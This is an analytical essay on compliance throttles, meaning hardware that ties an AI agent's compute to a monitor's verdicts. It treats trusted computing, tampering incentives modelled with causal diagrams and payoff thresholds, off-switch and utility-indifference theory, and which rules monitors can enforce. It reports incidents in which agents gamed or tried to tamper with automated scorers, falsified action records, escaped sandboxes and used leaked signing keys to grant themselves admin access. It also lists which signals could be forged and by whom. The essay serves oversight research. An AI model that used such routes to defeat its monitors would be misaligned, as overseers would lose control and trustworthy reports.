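# Protecting compliance throttles from the AI systems they limit

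## What a compliance throttle is and what it has to trust

A compliance throttle is a mechanism that ties an AI system's computing power to its conduct. The system runs at full speed, or keeps its full access to machines, only while a monitor reports that it is obeying some rule. If the monitor reports a violation or stops reporting, the throttle slows the system or cuts it off. The idea belongs to compute governance, the branch of AI policy that governs AI through chips. Chips suit this purpose, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), because large training runs need visible buildings and a lot of power, sellers can refuse a buyer, and engineers can count arithmetic operations. Most of the hardware a throttle would need has been proposed but not built.

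Suppose a company rents a cluster of AI chips from a cloud provider and sets an AI agent to work on it, writing and testing software for weeks with little supervision. A regulator permits this on the condition that the agent does not use the cluster to train other AI models. Every ten minutes, a monitor reads the chips' activity counters and the list of programs that have started since the last check. It checks these against the rule and sends a signed verdict to a control circuit on each chip. The circuit lets the chip run normally for another ten minutes if the verdict is good. If the verdict is bad or none arrives, the circuit slows the chip to a fraction of its normal speed until somebody has investigated.

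Published designs differ widely in how much performance they leave a throttled chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated a throttle that cuts a chip's performance on AI work by up to 80 per cent. A licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari describes, would leave an unlicensed chip 1 per cent of its performance.

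### The parts and the parties

The cycle has four parts: the compliance monitor, which measures and judges the agent; the throttle, which slows the chips; the channel, which carries the monitor's verdict to the throttle; and the authority, which sets the rule. It helps to distinguish them because an agent trying to regain its speed needs to defeat only one. The chips end up running at full speed if the agent deceives the monitor, forges the verdict or disables the throttle's control circuit, or if the authority persuades itself to loosen the rule.

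Ma and Forzani separate detection from enforcement in the same way. Any detector may trigger their throttle, provided that the trigger's path stays inside the same protected zone as the throttle. They require a cryptographic check on any trigger from outside the chip, because the AI model or hostile people may try to intercept or block it. The chip in their design runs at full speed unless it is ordered to slow down, so an agent can defeat the throttle by blocking the order. Blocking messages would not help an agent on the rented cluster, where the chip slows down unless permission keeps arriving. That agent would have to obtain a good verdict it does not deserve.

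In technical terms, the authority is whoever holds a signing key. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving a deployed agent its computing budget as a signed licence, which a circuit on the chip enforces locally. Whoever holds the key that the circuit accepts is then the governing authority, even if the law names someone else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) leaves open who that should be, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If the owner holds the key and also runs the agent, the owner can lift the throttle at any time. *Resourced Authority* also proposes that the people an agent affects decide together whether it may keep running. The agent could manipulate those people, which no circuit can prevent and which the paper names as the central open problem of its scheme.

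A compliance throttle involves several parties. The governed system is the agent. The operator is the company that runs the agent, here the cloud provider's customer. The chip maker builds the throttle, and the regulator writes the rule and perhaps holds the key.

The operator has some reason to support the monitor, since it takes the blame if its agent does harm, but it also has a financial reason to resist the throttle. A slowed cluster finishes less work for what is presumably the same rent, and a false alarm costs as much as a true one. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe strong competitive pressure to release products quickly, and expect the power of large models to give some actors a strong incentive to evade the hardware. Chandra and colleagues say more bluntly that a deployer will not adopt, as a product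 feature, a mechanism that constrains it. They see three ways the mechanism could be adopted: through a legal mandate, by a cooperative whose members want the control, or as a laboratory's internal checkpoint. To soften the mandate, they would cap the operator's liability for conduct inside the authorised limits. It is unclear whether a company would value that cap more than an unthrottled cluster.

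An operator who sides with the agent can provide what it lacks, such as administrator passwords, the right to install software, and someone to handle the hardware. Ma and Forzani therefore allow for an adversary that is an AI model, a malicious person, or both together, and grant the person physical access to the chip. They assume only that neither can alter the chip's circuits. An operator can also help the agent without intending harm. For example, a company that lets its agent administer the cluster for convenience gives it the administrator passwords.

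### Hosts, guests and enclaves

On the rented cluster, the cloud provider's management software is the host, and the agent's workload is a guest running under it. The hypervisor is the host software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and keeps them apart, so that the agent's company and a hospital, for example, can share a server without reading each other's memory. Firmware, the low-level software stored on each device that starts it and controls its hardware, runs below both host and guest. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, which a monitor could read. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and they are accessed through firmware interfaces, so Ansari considers them the weakest available basis for a meter that has to withstand an adversary.

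A host can normally read and change whatever its guests are doing. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of the hardware that prevents this by protecting code and data from the hypervisor and even from the machine's owner. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way, while Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The H100 has an enclave on the AI chip itself.

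Chip makers developed these products largely for customers who did not want to trust the host. A throttle has nearly the opposite need, because its monitor must be protected from the guest. The monitor also needs protection from whoever runs the host, since operators stand to gain from tampering with it. Running the monitor in an enclave helps protect it, but running the agent in one may leave the monitor unable to observe what the agent does.

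Every check on a piece of software relies on an earlier check, and the chain has to end at a root of trust, usually a key and a little code fixed in hardware. Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 at manufacture, and at start-up the chip verifies that its firmware carries a valid signature.

A protection's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For the rented cluster, this includes the counters and the firmware that reads them, the monitor and the machine it runs on, the key that signs the verdicts, the control circuit, the factory that made the chip, and the people who can approve an update.

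### The reference monitor

The best standard for judging such a list is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). It reports a specialist panel's findings on what the US Air Force would need in order to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The panel worried less about intruders than about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the operating system. An AI agent on a rented cluster fits that description fairly well, since it has permission to be there and runs code it wrote itself.

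Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a file or a device against a list of what its user may do. He set three requirements for it:

- It must always be invoked. If the check lapses for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a user can alter is worth nothing.
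- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson applied these to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, then the check ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The system was also open to tampering, since several teams had attacked it successfully.

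He still thought such attacks were a poor test. When a hired team fails to break in, he wrote, one can conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown". The same is true of any throttle if the main evidence for its security is that nobody has beaten it yet.

The requirement of constant invocation covers more than a single chip, because an agent that can move its work to a machine without a throttle escapes the limit. There will be plenty of such machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that data-centre chips with no governance features will stay in service for a substantial period, even if every new chip has them.

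The throttle can be much smaller than the monitor. Ma and Forzani estimate that theirs needs fewer than roughly 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each, so an engineer can hope to check it exhaustively. A monitor that only counts operations can also be simple, but judging whether an agent is doing something harmful may take a large model whose workings are opaque. Attestation, the signed report of what a machine ran, does not help with that judgement. Chandra and colleagues observe that it can establish that a certain model used a certain amount of computing, but not whether the result did harm. More ambitious rules therefore get weaker enforcement, because the more judgement a rule calls for, the less the monitor resembles anything that Anderson would have certified.

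Ansari argues for a softer standard on tampering. Governance hardware should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies, and against states it should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear safeguards do. Relying on later detection makes sense against a government that fears exposure, but it works poorly against an AI system, which may have no reputation to lose and may finish what it was doing before inspectors arrive.

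Anderson also listed what his concept took for granted: the system knows who its users are, somebody guards the building, the communication lines are protected, and the hardware works properly. An air force could supply most of that with locks and procedures, but a throttle can't count on any of it when the operator holds the chip and has a reason to open it.

### What exists in late 2026

Researchers have proposed several ways to build all or part of a throttle. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose hardware that runs only programs with a machine-checkable proof that they meet the rules. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that work only while they hold a valid licence, and in *The Open-Weight Paradox* an expired licence can slow the chip instead of stopping it. Petrie and colleagues would seal a guarantee processor into a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip,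 where it can monitor everything going in and out. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, designed a hypervisor to contain a model that is trying to escape.

How close is any of this? Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms in April 2026 on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that functional prototypes or production systems exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers ideas that are technically plausible and lack a working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear path to a device. These are the ratings that bear most directly on a throttle:

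| Mechanism | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider suspends or limits a customer | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial enclaves | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Meter on the chip that counts operations | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable claims from a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D |
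| Licences that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Several parties must sign before a training run starts | Speculative |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published literature, and secret or proprietary work may be further along. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The twenty rated mechanisms don't include proof-checking hardware or Guillotine, which needs a new kind of processor. By the scale's definitions, both would rate "requires R&D" at best. Ma and Forzani's throttle appeared three months after the ratings, but they tested it on a simulated chip, so the rating for enforcement hardware stays about the same. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years after a decision to build, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's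 chips to carry the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design can work, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

The option a regulator could order today is therefore the one in the top row of the table, in which the cloud provider takes chips away from a customer who breaks the rule. Providers do this routinely. But it works only on rented machines, a customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules, and the trusted computing base includes the provider's staff and its whole management system.

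Interested parties also argue about readiness. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress was considering in November 2026 for inclusion in its annual defence legislation, would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a story in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. His account fits the ratings, in which software checks of location count as near-term. Those checks establish roughly where a chip is, whereas a throttle has to detect what the chip is doing and then act on it.

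## Why a throttled system gains from defeating its monitor

The agent on the rented cluster will finish its software sooner at full speed, and it needs a good verdict from the monitor to run at full speed. A good verdict therefore helps with the work whether the agent earns it by following the rule or gets it by interfering with the monitor. This is true of any agent that is good at getting things done, even if it doesn't resent the rule or want its freedom.

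### The incentive as a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this kind of reasoning exact with causal influence diagrams. In such a diagram, arrows run from causes to their effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, another for its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise), and the rest for facts about the world. The simplest diagram of a throttle is a chain:

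action → verdict → available computing power → task success

Another arrow runs directly from action (the decision) to task success (the utility), because even with a fast chip, an agent that does no work can't complete its task.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a means to utility. The test for one is a thought experiment. Let the agent choose its effect on the variable separately from all the other effects of its decision, and see whether the choice matters. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

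E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where o is what the agent observes before deciding, U is its utility under that policy, and U(X_d) is the utility it would get if X alone took the value that some decision d would have given it.

Suppose the agent's best policy is to obey. If it still obeyed but received the verdict that a violation would have brought, the chips would slow down, the agent would complete less of its task, and its expected utility would fall. Because changing the verdict alone changes the agent's expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the verdict.

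Everitt and colleagues also prove a rule for finding such incentives from the arrows alone. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. "Admits" means that at least one set of numbers compatible with the diagram produces the incentive. For example, a throttle that did not slow the chips would have the same arrows but create no incentive. The rule is stronger when there is no such path, because then no set of numbers can produce the incentive.

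Engineers can use that guarantee. The agent would gain from controlling the key that signs the verdicts, but if nothing it does can affect the key, it has no instrumental control incentive over it. An earlier version of the theory, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), counted any variable that the agent would gain from manipulating at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that this overstates incentives, because it includes events that the agent could never bring about. Still, the 2019 paper already proposed using the theory to find the "influence points" that "need extra protection".

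The verdict itself is a harder case, because it has to depend on the agent's actions to be useful. The path from action through verdict to success therefore has to stay. The designer wants the agent to influence the verdict only by obeying, and so has to find and close every other route. The theory doesn't help find those routes, since it takes the arrows as given. It also covers only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

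### A worked example

The strength of the motive depends on what the system stands to gain and lose. In an illustrative case, full speed is worth 100 to the system and throttled speed 30. Obeying the rule reduces the value of full speed by 10, perhaps because the system has to do its task in a more roundabout way. If the monitor never errs, obeying yields 90 and openly breaking the rule yields 30. Tampering with the monitor yields 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, say because the authority shuts the system down. If tampering succeeds with probability p, it yields 100p on average, which is better than obeying only if p is above 90 per cent.

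If the monitor wrongly throttles an obedient system 20 per cent of the time, the system gets 30 − 10 = 20 on those occasions, because it still loses 10 by obeying. Obeying then yields 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 on average. The threshold falls to 76 per cent because obedience is worth less, even though the monitor is no easier to beat.

In general, let F be the value of full speed, T the value of throttled speed, c the cost of obeying, f the false-alarm rate and L what the system gets after a failed attempt. As long as obeying beats breaking the rule openly, tampering pays when

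p > (F − c − f(F − T) − L) / (F − L)

| Case | Obeying yields | Tampering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate monitor, rule costs 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 20% false alarms, rule costs 10 | 76 | 76% |
| 20% false alarms, rule costs 40 | 46 | 46% |
| Accurate monitor, rule costs 10, failure only means throttled speed | 90 | 86% |
| 20% false alarms, rule costs 10, failure only means throttled speed | 76 | 66% |

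A costly rule and a monitor prone to false alarms both strengthen the incentive to defeat the monitor. With these numbers, and with failure worth nothing, each extra point of cost lowers the threshold by one percentage point, and each extra percentage point of false alarms lowers it by 0.7. Companies face the same calculation, as Volkswagen did over its diesel emissions. A regulator might therefore make the throttle safer by lowering the cost of compliance more than by strengthening the monitor's protection.

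A throttle as severe as the RAND licensing scheme's makes open violation nearly worthless, but it also increases what an obedient system loses from each false alarm. If throttled speed is worth 1 instead of 30, a 20 per cent false-alarm rate lowers the value of obeying to about 70, which also lowers the threshold.

In the example, with an accurate monitor and a rule that burdens the system little, the defences need to defeat only slightly more than one attempt in ten to make tampering leave the system worse off on average. This assumes that the system knows its odds and that every failure has consequences. An overconfident system will tamper even when doing so is against its own interests. If failed attempts go unnoticed, the system can keep trying, and p becomes its chance of succeeding at least once.

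### Changing what the system wants

If the motive comes from the system's objective, a designer might try to change the objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is the best-known analysis of how to do this. In the game, a robot's objective is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. The robot moves first. It can act at once in a way that bypasses its off switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

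Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 100 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once yields 60 − 20 = 40 on average. If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, which yields 60 on average. The robot gains 20 by leaving the switch alone, because the human knows better than it does whether the plan is good.

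This depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being reasonably rational. If the human judges correctly only 75 per cent of the time, waiting yields 45 − 5 = 40, which is no better than acting. If the human is less reliable than that, the robot does better by disabling the switch. A robot that is certain its plan is worth 40 has nothing to learn from the human and can only lose by letting a fallible human stop it.

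Later work has mostly made these conditions more precise. The original paper relied on particular formulas for the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls typically unrealistic. The 2017 paper solves the game for any pattern of belief and error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates preferences to the robot, which uses them to estimate the human's utilities. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but the paper does not prove that uncertainty is enough. It also leaves open what happens when the human and robot interact repeatedly, as an agent and its monitor would every ten minutes.

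The result applies poorly to a throttle. The agent on the cluster is trying to finish software and may not weigh what the regulator wants. Even if it did, it would learn little about whether its plan is good from a monitor that mechanically applies a known rule. It would have even less reason to defer to a monitor that often errs.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a blunter approach, utility indifference, in *Utility Indifference* (2010), and Soares and colleagues analysed it in *Corrigibility* (2015). If nobody presses the off switch, the agent gets its normal utility. If somebody does, it gets a utility for shutting down plus a compensating term, which the designer sets so that the agent's expected total is the same either way. The agent therefore has no reason to prevent or cause the press.

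In the worked example, compensation would mean adding 70 whenever the monitor throttles the system. An obedient system would then get 90 whatever the verdict, so false alarms would no longer matter. But a system that breaks the rule would get 100 whatever the verdict, so it would have no motive to tamper or to obey. The throttle would still slow a system that misbehaves, but would no longer deter misbehavior.

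Everitt and colleagues use a related fix in their example of a recommender system that can get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. They would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user, so changing opinions would not increase its reward. The equivalent for a throttle would be to score the agent on what it would have achieved at a fixed speed, but this has the same drawback as compensation.

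Soares and colleagues also found that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its switch working, or to build one into other agents it creates. They concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements. Both the off-switch result and utility indifference are also hard to apply in practice, because they assume that somebody can write down the system's objective. Developers of language models instead reward outputs that score well and then have to find out what they have trained.

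### What the OpenAI agents did in July 2026

The clearest case of AI systems working against their evaluator comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer).

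According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research. The isolation between agents failed because they could start the board using only their ordinary permission to install software from a shared repository. OpenAI later removed that repository from the research environment.

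The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' efforts to defeat their automated scorer, and stealing answers was not the main aim. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents it examined expressed clear interest in falsifying their records. About 7 per cent of the records contained false entries, all apparently small trials.

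The agents worked hard to defeat a check that did not exist, because a published description of the test had led them to believe the scorer would examine how they obtained their flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer never did. A throttle could likewise provoke tampering if a system holds a false belief about its monitor.

The agents' circumstances also fit the payoff example fairly well, because many of them had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An agent with an impossible task gains nothing by obeying, so even a slim chance of cheating successfully is an improvement.

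Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, because the results would help the other agents. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. This weakens the assumption that the risk of failure deters a system, because other copies may keep what one copy learned even if the authority punishes that copy.

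On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different unreleased model gained control of one of the company's research clusters, which it then began to rebuild. The agents had found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents, which let them issue themselves administrator credentials. A throttle that trusts signed verdicts could fail in the same way if an agent obtained the signing key and issued itself favourable verdicts. Satter and Seetharaman, reporting on OpenAI's account, write that agents also targeted automated evaluation systems to hide evidence of cheating, but did not affect the records those systems reviewed. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and did not answer when the reporters asked whether that meant there had been some.

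None of this involved a throttle. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which did not affect their computing power. It is a small step to infer that a throttled system would act the same way to gain speed, but it is still an inference.

For evidence of motive, METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before acting. These are good evidence of the reasons the agents gave themselves. In the cases METR saw, an agent that reasoned about falsifying its record always had the automated scorer in mind. But METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. It also could not run the model behind most of the activity, so it could not check whether a different belief about the scorer would have changed the outcome. Its remit did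 not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, to settle that question, METR would want to rerun the models, reproduce the behaviour and remove parts of the training data to see what changes.

### Measuring the tendency

Anthropic's sandbox tests measure how often a model breaks out of its limits when it can. In November 2026 the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, which has extra safeguards against misuse. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is less prone to escape in controlled tests. An outside partner had caught the previous version,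 Mythos 5.1, using a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

The improvement suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour from one version to the next. But a count of escapes doesn't show whether the model held back in the other cases because it respected the limits or because it recognised a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

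Even a low rate can matter for a system that gets many chances, and the agent on the cluster receives 144 verdicts a day. If, for illustration, a model took 3 per cent of its opportunities to escape and each was independent of the others, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of taking at least one in a hundred opportunities. Real opportunities are not independent, and many may be less tempting than those in a test, so a throttled agent might escape far less often.

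In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) come closest to identifying motive, because they changed a model's beliefs and then observed its behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about its grader guide its behaviour. Their term "grader" covers both a scorer in training and a monitor in deployment, so the concept applies directly to a throttle.

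Two copies of the same model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Training on documents is more work than stating these preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may take a statement in the prompt for a test. The grader and the leadership were given opposite preferences because otherwise a model that did what the grader liked might only have inferred that everybody else liked it too.

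Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent. More of this training had made the model far more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

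To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party every time on short programming tasks. They also compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained in how to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained in cheating.

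These experiments provide causal evidence, which METR's transcripts and Anthropic's sandbox tests can't. But they were limited to coding tasks, and the results on broken promises come from intermediate versions of a single model, o3. They also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. And they mainly measured whether a model tries to please its grader, not whether it attacks it. The difference may be small, though, because the o3 versions looked for or opened the grading code in up to a third of samples on some tests.

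A throttle is meant to make a system behave well, and a reward-seeking system would do so under an accurate monitor. Where the monitor's verdicts differ from what the rule requires, the system would follow the monitor. A regulator who saw only the verdicts could not tell this system from one that respected the rule.

### Are these drives, or accidents of training?

Developers tend to interpret the incidents as evidence of something weaker than a drive. OpenAI calls the July conduct "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". It had trained the model responsible for most of that conduct to be persistent and to work with other agents, then gave it impossible tasks and ran it without the usual safeguards. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions could cut a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.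 Some agents read the message board and refused to take part, including one that reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical".

Anthropic has had incidents that look even more like failures of instruction. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. A search that started from 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and says this behaviour was aimed at finishing the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal".

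All this is decent evidence against a fixed desire to escape control. It is much less reassuring about throttles, because the incentive in the diagram doesn't require the system to have a goal of its own. A system that disables its monitor to finish its user's software sooner has still defeated the throttle.

Calling a behaviour an artefact of training does not make it go away. OpenAI found that probing of its infrastructure and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. The agents had also cheated on tasks unrelated to hacking. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, finds that more worrying than cheating on security tests, where breaking in is the assignment. In Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents*, he compares it to a pupil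 who cheats in every class instead of just one.

The accident view is right that the tendency varies greatly with training, instructions and the task. Anthropic's risk report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would appear in every context, from misalignment that appears only in some. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its tests have missed severe pervasive misalignment, but admits that there may be context-dependent forms "that are harder to find and more harmful than we expect". A throttled system could spend weeks in such a context if its task is hard, the rule gets in the way and the monitor keeps raising false alarms.

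## What the monitor can measure and which rules it can enforce

There are some rules that no monitor can enforce, however well engineers protect it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens.

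### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, after which nothing can put it right. In symbols, let P be the set of runs that the rule permits. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that

σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ.

A cap on total operations meets this definition. If the agent on the rented cluster may use at most 10²⁴ operations, a run that breaks the cap does so at one particular operation, and nothing the agent does later can lower the total. To enforce the cap, the monitor only has to count operations and stop the chips before the total exceeds 10²⁴.

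The monitor cannot enforce the rule "the agent will eventually report truthfully on its work" because there is never a moment when the agent has definitely broken it. An agent that has reported nothing for a month could still report tomorrow. If the monitor stops the agent anyway, it may stop one that was about to comply. The monitor would also need a way to tell truthful reports from false ones, as it would for any rule about honesty.

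A regulator can get round the waiting problem by setting a deadline. A monitor can enforce a deadline measured in the program's own steps, because it can stop the program, but not one measured in seconds, because it can't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. In one example, nobody may log in for three units of time after a failure, and a monitor can enforce this by blocking logins. In another, the system must answer every request within three units, and the monitor can only record that time ran out. For the cluster, "report every hour" works better as "no computing once an hour has passed since the last report", because the throttle controls the computing.

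A monitor also cannot enforce rules that compare one run with another. Schneider gives the example of information flow. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on whether its output would have been different if the secret had been different, but the monitor observes only the run that took place. For the same reason, it cannot enforce a rule that the agent must behave the same whether or not anyone is testing it. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages once a program has read a file. That blocks harmless messages too, and a more burdensome rule gives the agent a stronger reason to tamper.

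The throttle on the cluster is weaker than Schneider's monitor because it checks every ten minutes instead of before every step. It has to act while at least ten minutes' worth of operations remain to enforce a cap. It also only slows the chips. A chip at a fifth of its normal speed still reaches the cap eventually, so enforcing a hard cap requires stopping the chips completely.

### What a monitor gains by changing actions

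*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) described monitors that can stop a program, suppress its actions or insert new ones. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same authors, proved that these monitors can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, and some other rules.

One of their examples is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. A halting monitor can't enforce this, for the same reason it can't enforce eventual reporting. An editing monitor can enforce it by holding back the program's actions, letting the program continue as though they had gone through, and releasing them all once the audit happens. If the audit never happens, none of the actions take effect, which the rule permits. Databases use much the same method to make sure a transaction goes through completely or not at all.

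The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's opening stretches obey it. Some useful rules are not renewal properties, such as the rule that a program must eventually release every resource it takes, because a program that uses several resources could obey it while always holding at least one.

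On the cluster, an editing monitor could keep the agent's finished software from leaving until the agent has filed its report, though the monitor would still have to recognise an acceptable report. But it can't hold back an email and make it look sent if the agent needs the reply. It also can't undo computing that the chips have already done, although it can withhold the results. Editing therefore suits rules about what leaves the cluster better than rules about how the agent uses the cluster.

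### The available signals

These theorems assume that the monitor receives a correct and complete account of the program's steps, but a real monitor has to work from measurements. The proposal that includes the guarantee processor is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). *Part II* of its report (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists most of the signals an AI chip offers. The table adds the agent's inputs and outputs, and its internal activations (the numbers a model computes between input and output).

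| Signal | A rule it could support | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation counters | A cap on total operations | Whoever controls the chip's firmware or the software that reads the counters |
| Power draw | No training of AI models | For the chip's own readings, whoever controls that software; for a separate probe, someone with physical access |
| Network traffic | A limit on how many chips work together | Whoever controls the network cards and switches |
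| Memory use and contents | A limit on the size of a model | Whoever controls the components between the memory and the monitor |
| Inputs and outputs | No commands to certain machines | The agent, which writes its own outputs, and anyone who can edit the logs |
| Internal activations | No attempts to deceive the monitor | The operator, who could supply values from another model |

Few rules can be enforced using only one signal. Operation counters measure how much computing was done, but not what it was for. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a company says that 20 per cent of its computing is training and the rest is inference (running finished models), when the whole data centre is training one model. A single chip's activity doesn't reveal a large training run, since each chip appears to be doing ordinary matrix arithmetic. The monitor also needs to measure the traffic between chips to establish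 that they are working together. Several independent signals are also harder to forge than one, because the forger has to keep them all consistent.

Memory contents are probably the most informative hardware signal, since they include the model itself. But a monitor on a separate device has to read them through other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker could fake the result. When they wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked outside devices from reading the chip's memory, so an operator who used it to protect the agent's data would also have hidden that data from the monitor.

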